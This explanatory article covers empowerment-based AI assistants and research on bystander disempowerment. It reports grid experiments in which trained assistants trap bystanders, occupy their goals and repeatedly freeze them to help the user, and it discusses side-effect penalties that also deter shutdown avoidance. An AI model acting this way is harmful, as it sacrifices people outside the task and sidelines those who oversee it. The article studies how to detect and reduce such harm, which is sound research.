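| Flipping either switch changes the light | 0 bits | 0 bits |

As long as the two people choose independently, their shares can't add up to more than the entropy of the light $L$:

$$I(A^U;L)+I(A^B;L)\;\le\;H(L)\;\le\;1\text{ bit}.$$

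An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment therefore connects the light to the user's switch and leaves the bystander with no control over it. The limit applies only to things that people share. If the assistant clears a corridor that both of them use, both can gain.

With the last wiring, neither person has any influence because each person's flips are noise to the other. If the bystander left their switch alone, the user would have the full bit of influence.

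### Several agents seeking control

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, from April 2026, builds its method on this kind of noise. It treats a group as an interference channel, a model from telecommunications in which several senders disturb each other's receivers. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and everyone else's actions interfere with it. For two agents and a single sensed quantity, one agent's empowerment is

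$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{gP}{N+hQ}\Big),$$

where $P$ is the power the agent puts into its actions, $Q$ is the other agent's power, and $N$ is the sensor's own noise. The factors $g$ and $h$ measure how strongly each agent's actions reach the sensor. If $gP=3$ and $N=1$, the agent has 1 bit when the other agent is idle and half a bit when $hQ=2$.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each pendulum has its own agent, which turns only that pendulum's hinge and senses only its angle. When both agents maximise their own empowerment and one has a much stronger motor, the stronger pendulum usually swings upright, stays there and holds the other one down. With similar motors, both pendulums can get upright, though each agent then generally has less empowerment than one whose pendulum dominates the other. If one agent instead maximises its partner's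 empowerment, the partner's pendulum can get upright even if its motor is too weak to lift it alone.

Another experiment uses a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With only this tendency, the agents soon all fly in one direction and lose control over their individual headings. When each agent also maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays higher.

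When all but one of 100 agents maximised the empowerment of a single "leader", the leader flew against the flock and the others lined up with each other. They gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from them. These agents were at least pursuing their own aim, whereas a bystander does not share the assistant's aim and has no say in it.

### Measuring what a bystander loses

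The July 2026 version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and colleagues, defines this loss by comparing two assistants in the same environment. One is the trained assistant, with policy $\pi_A$. The other is a reference assistant, with policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in the experiments acts at random. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over a fixed horizon, added up over time with discounting, bystander disempowerment is the difference

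$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They define a trade-off action as one that raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least a set amount, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant chooses such actions often enough, and its other effects don't make up for the loss, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, suppose it takes four more trade-off actions than the reference assistant, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits, and everything else it does restores at most 1 bit. The bystander then loses at least 0.2 bits.

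This result restates the theorem's assumptions more than it predicts what will happen, because the theorem assumes a limit on every effect that could reverse it. It does make clear that the assistant has to take harmful opportunities, not just have them.

### Four kinds of assistant on a small grid

The experiments use 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest path to their current goals, and a new goal appears at random whenever one of them arrives. Neither can walk through a box.

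Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. They call the second method goal inference, although that assistant's observations include the goal, according to an appendix. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and counted those in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
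|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives produced similar rates for assistants with a body. The differences in the last two rows are much too large to be due to chance, and since both assistants faced the same layouts, these differences must come from the training objectives.

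The layouts with the greatest losses show how the harm comes about:

- An assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened with the empowerment objective but not with goal inference.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way.
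- In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Freezing the bystander accounts for the 96%. An assistant that pursues the user's goal benefits from freezing a bystander who might get in the way. The empowerment-maximising assistant gains little from preventing a bystander's actual move, because it scores the user's situation by simulating the next few steps with a bystander who moves at random, whatever the real bystander is about to do.

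Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. It seems to require that the simulated bystander keeps moving after being frozen. If the simulation held the bystander still, freezing would remove a source of noise and could raise the user's score. An assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might therefore have more reason to freeze them, so the low rate of 27% may depend on this error in the simulation.

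### How to read the rates

The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would disempower them in about half of the layouts. Most of the rates are near or below half, and only the 96% rate is far above it. The experiments are good evidence that assistants can harm bystanders, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

The results also depend on the reference, a random assistant that shuffles boxes and, where it has the ability, freezes the bystander by chance. A trained assistant that seldom freezes anyone can look harmless by comparison, so it is hard to conclude from the table that more capable assistants do less harm, even with the empowerment objective. The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because random moves would sometimes have freed them; an assistant that did nothing would have left them no better off.

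The measurement also differs from the definition. The bystander in these grids always heads straight for a known goal, so by the written definition their effective empowerment would be close to zero with any assistant. The program instead tries each of the bystander's possible first actions, lets everyone move at random for the rest of the three steps, and calculates the mutual information between the first action and the bystander's final position, weighting all first actions equally.

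The assistant also moves at random in these simulated steps. The estimate therefore reflects the positions the assistant has brought about, such as a box in the bystander's way, but not how the assistant would react to the bystander, for example by undoing whatever the bystander does.

A three-step horizon is not very short for this world, since three steps are enough to get from the centre of an empty 5×5 grid to 21 of its 25 squares. It would be far too short for a shared office, where an assistant that books every meeting room for the next month takes away options that nobody will miss until later. The layouts were also unusual because the generator boxed in the user and generally left the bystander a clear path to their first goal, so the user had much to gain and the bystander had much to lose. The simulated people also never adapt, whereas a real bystander might complain or ask the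 user to call off the assistant.

### Side effects and lost influence

Researchers studying side effects had already looked at how an agent can avoid damage that its reward doesn't penalise. Two of their measures resemble empowerment because they are also based on keeping options open, but the options are the agent's own.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $x$:

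$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$, falls with the number of steps the agent needs to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. The penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, because breaking a hundred puts more states out of reach.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalise each action $a$ by

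$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the most reward of type $i$ the agent could still collect and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown or acquiring new abilities. Surprisingly, the extra reward functions can be random, and five of them were enough to prevent side effects in a small test.

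Suppose a robot carries off a bystander's walking frame and could bring it back at any moment. Within a few steps, the robot can still do almost everything it could do before, so both penalties are small. But if the bystander can't walk without the frame, their one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 0. If the robot instead breaks a vase in an empty room, both penalties can be large while the bystander's control over where they go stays the same. The measures cover different kinds of harm, and an assistant could use them together.

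Yang and colleagues claim a subtler advantage for their measure, effective empowerment. It would detect when a bystander loses control over a state that remains reachable only because someone else brings it about. For example, a door might open and close on the assistant's schedule and no longer respond to the bystander. Their estimate of effective empowerment might miss this loss because it replaces the assistant's schedule with random moves.

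The older research also shows that a measure meant to protect bystanders can make a robot interfere with them if it uses the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. A robot that tries to keep its starting state reachable takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. The robot has no such incentive if the baseline is what would have happened without its action.

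Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how a designer encodes actions. The objection applies to the measurements on the grids, because they use an estimate that weights all actions equally and so changes when actions are duplicated. The channel capacity itself stays the same.

### Including bystanders in the objective

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried maximising an equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts in which a person has to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a far higher share than in the main experiment.

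In those 106 layouts, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less. In the one layout the paper illustrates, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The test didn't cover the main layouts, so it's unclear how much the bystander would gain or the user would lose there.

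The paper attributes this objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), by Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues, but joint empowerment has a different meaning there. It is the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state, so it measures what the group can do as a unit, regardless of who within the group can do it. For the landing light, it is 1 bit with all three wirings, including the one that gives the user sole control.

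That is less of a problem when everyone has the same aim, as in the paper's experiments, where no agent had interests that the others could sacrifice. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Adding joint empowerment as an extra reward raised their success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% of episodes and cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%. Three simulated cars also collided less often at junctions (5.6% against 12.7%). The paper's version of transfer empowerment, which measures how much one agent's action could affect another agent's next action, helped a listener follow a speaker's directions. In the harder version of that task, it raised the listener's rate of reaching its target from 40.5% to 61.1%.

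Moving through a crowd is a better test, because the robot has its own destination and everyone around it is a bystander. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) rewarded a robot both for reaching its goal safely and for the empowerment of five simulated pedestrians. The table compares its average travel times with those of a robot trained without the empowerment reward. A third robot was invisible to the pedestrians, so it had to avoid them by itself.

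| Robot | Robot's time | Pedestrians' time |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for pedestrians' empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s |
| Trained without this reward | 10.6 s | 10.7 s |
| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 s | 9.1 s |

On average, the empowerment reward delayed the robot by 0.3 seconds and saved each pedestrian 1.6 seconds. The robot let people pass, while the robot without the reward cut across their paths. Thirty people then steered one of the pedestrians on a screen and rated the robots' social behaviour from 1 to 10, and the robot with the empowerment reward scored highest. The trade-off between the robot's time and the pedestrians' time was much better than the one on the grids, probably because the robot can usually get out of a pedestrian's way by waiting briefly.

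*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses pedestrians' empowerment to evaluate robots rather than to train them. The researchers ran 500 simulated trials for each of four navigation methods. Empowerment fell as people converged on the centre of the scene and recovered as they moved apart, and it was lower in larger crowds. It also distinguished between some of the methods.

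A robot can score highly without being safe, though. A collision ended the trial, so the average left out whatever would have followed. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that methods with low success rates can still score well. The score also averages over everyone present. If a robot pins one of five pedestrians against a wall, lowering their empowerment from 2 bits to 0, and the other four rise from 2 to 2.5 bits, the average doesn't change. The researchers didn't ask any real pedestrians whether the score matched their experience.

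### Whose empowerment should count

A sum has the same weakness as an average, because it allows an assistant to take one person's last bit of empowerment if eleven others gain 0.1 bits each. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to the people with the least power, which makes such exchanges harder to justify, but someone still has to decide how much more weight to give. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. In practice, the assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, including people who have just arrived.

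Giving bystanders their own assistants may not protect them. With the linked pendulums, two agents that each sought their own control cooperated only when their strengths were similar. If the same holds for assistants, the person with the more capable one would get control of the landing light. People can also deliberately use an assistant to gain power over others, a problem that Sharma and colleagues leave to future research.

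An assistant could also be allowed to serve its user as long as no bystander loses empowerment, but this rule would forbid too much. Locking a front door takes an option away from every passer-by, and an assistant that gave passers-by equal weight might leave it unlocked. Blocking a hospital corridor also takes an option away from strangers, and the loss in bits may be the same, but strangers have a right to use the corridor and no right to enter the house. An assistant would have to learn about these rights from law, custom or the people concerned, because channel capacity doesn't include them.
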